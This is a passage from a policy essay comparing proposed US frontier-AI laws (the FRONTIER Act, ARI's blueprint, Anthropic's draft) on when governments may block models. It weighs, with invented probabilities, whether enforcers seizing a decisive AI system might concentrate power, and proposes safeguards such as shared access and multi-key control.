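| ARI's blueprint | Senior officials named in the law | Present or imminent severe harm | The government must petition within 72 hours |
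| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | Before any order |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. A final order could then run for 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making fresh findings. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional claims. A provisional order that lapsed on day 45 without a final one might therefore never come before a judge. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, or $1.35 billion for one violation that continued through the first 135 days.

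The Act covers only developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A developer faces heavier duties if it also took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and the heaviest duties when those amounts reach $5 billion and $10 billion. Like the size trigger in California's SB 53, these thresholds do not depend on how a developer compares with its rivals.

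One part of the bill does depend indirectly on exclusivity. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's help in developing a cyber weapon if that help "is not publicly available". A hacking ability that only one company holds could therefore qualify, while the same ability in a publicly sold model might not. But the incident would have to threaten the same level of casualties or damage as under SB 53, and a director's quiet takeover of a ministry's network might not meet that threshold.

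Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on October 16, makes blocking a model much harder. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or to evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but critics note that the draft does not tell it to weigh the harm of not issuing one. Evaluators could certify themselves, which one lawyer expects to produce "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Hashim considers the draft's provisions on security and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

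Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company had shared its draft bill with a few congressional offices and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted in law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override state laws. The government had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, which makes the draft's caution about government power easier to understand. That caution also suits a company that would rather not have regulators block its models.

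*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have prepared their own draft, with a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed going much further by permanently banning superintelligence and creating a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee.

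### The enforcer as the next holder

To take a decisive system from a private company, an enforcer must know where the system is, be able to stop it and have enough force to overcome a refusal. If the enforcer is a government, it would then control both the system and an army, so a rule meant to prevent the concentration of power could end up concentrating it further.

An enforcer that takes over a company's AI system might be more dangerous than the company, even if it is less likely to try to seize power. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leaders of a company with sole control of a system have a 2% chance of trying to seize power and a 20% chance of succeeding if they try. The risk of a successful seizure is 0.4%. Officials who take over the system might be half as likely to try, at 1%, but three times as likely to succeed, at 60%, because they already command soldiers and police.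 The risk then rises to 0.6%. With these chances of success, the transfer lowers the risk only if officials are less than a third as likely to try.

Recent events support part of this worry. In 2026 the US defence secretary threatened to use emergency powers to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions, and a court found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. As far as anyone knows, nobody was planning a coup, but within days of the company's refusal, officials used powers that Congress had granted for other purposes.

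An enforcer can also shift power without accessing an AI system. If it freezes the leading developer's model for 135 days, a rival four months behind can catch up and perhaps become the only holder of such a model. Officials could freeze a company they dislike and leave an ally alone, or choose a criterion that only their opponent would fail.

However, a government does not need a control-based trigger to do these things. The June order against Fable and Mythos came without one, as did the NSA's reported request to pause code-breaking research. Leaving private holders alone is also risky, because a company that could overpower the state would not be accountable to voters. The objection is therefore much stronger against seizing a system than against requiring a company to report who uses it.

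### Four ways to restrain the enforcer

One safeguard is to have separate bodies declare that a developer has crossed a line, choose the consequence and carry it out. The FRONTIER Act does this only in part. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary who licenses the evaluators, and can issue an order without the Under Secretary's agreement. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* also criticizes the bill for doing so little to set up the Under Secretary's office. Outside the department, the Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days, and state attorneys general could enforce some of the Act's penalties if they opted in.

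Formal independence within the executive branch offers less protection. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, although the law that created the agency allowed removal only for specific causes. Splitting authority also makes it harder to approve justified orders. If three bodies, deciding independently, each have an 80% chance of approving a justified order, all three will approve it only about 51% of the time.

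Court review is slower but harder for a president to remove. Anthropic won its case in California six months after the government acted against it, then lost a related case in Washington, where the judges gave more weight to the defence department's judgment. Requiring a judge to approve an order in advance gives better protection, but a dangerous holder would learn of the hearing and could copy the weights before it ends. ARI's 72-hour limit seems the better compromise, since the government can act at once but must quickly justify itself in court. ARI's scheme would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

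Automatic duties leave officials less room to choose their targets. If every developer with fewer than five outside users had to report to the same office by the same date, a president could not easily exempt an ally. But officials still have to establish the facts and update the thresholds. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its coverage thresholds but not lower them, so a friendly official could exempt a company by raising the spending threshold above its budget. And few people would want an automatic rule to break up a company based on an uncertain estimate of its lead.

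The most promising safeguard is to choose consequences that spread access instead of transferring it. Suppose three independent organisations received the system in the invented example. Suppose also that each was as likely to attempt a seizure as the original company, but had only a 3% chance of success because the other two could detect and resist it. The total risk would be about 0.18%, less than half the original. The enforcer would never operate the system and could not keep it for itself.

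Somebody still has to choose the recipients. In the Google case, the Justice Department and the states judge which rivals qualify for the data. A law on frontier AI could reduce this power by fixing the criteria in advance, for instance by admitting anyone who maintains software that more than a million people use. It could also admit the legislature, the courts and state governments, so that a national government could not exclude the bodies meant to check it. Marciniak would also want universities to have enough computing power to test companies' claims without depending on those companies.

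The FRONTIER Act excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A federal agency that was the sole user of a decisive model could therefore fall outside the Act, whatever the effect on everyone else.

Giving more people access to a system that excels at designing weapons would be dangerous. A law could instead require the developer, a court and a committee of the legislature each to supply a separate digital key before anyone could use the system, so that any one of them could block its use. This would protect against misuse by a president as well as a chief executive, as long as nobody had already copied the weights.
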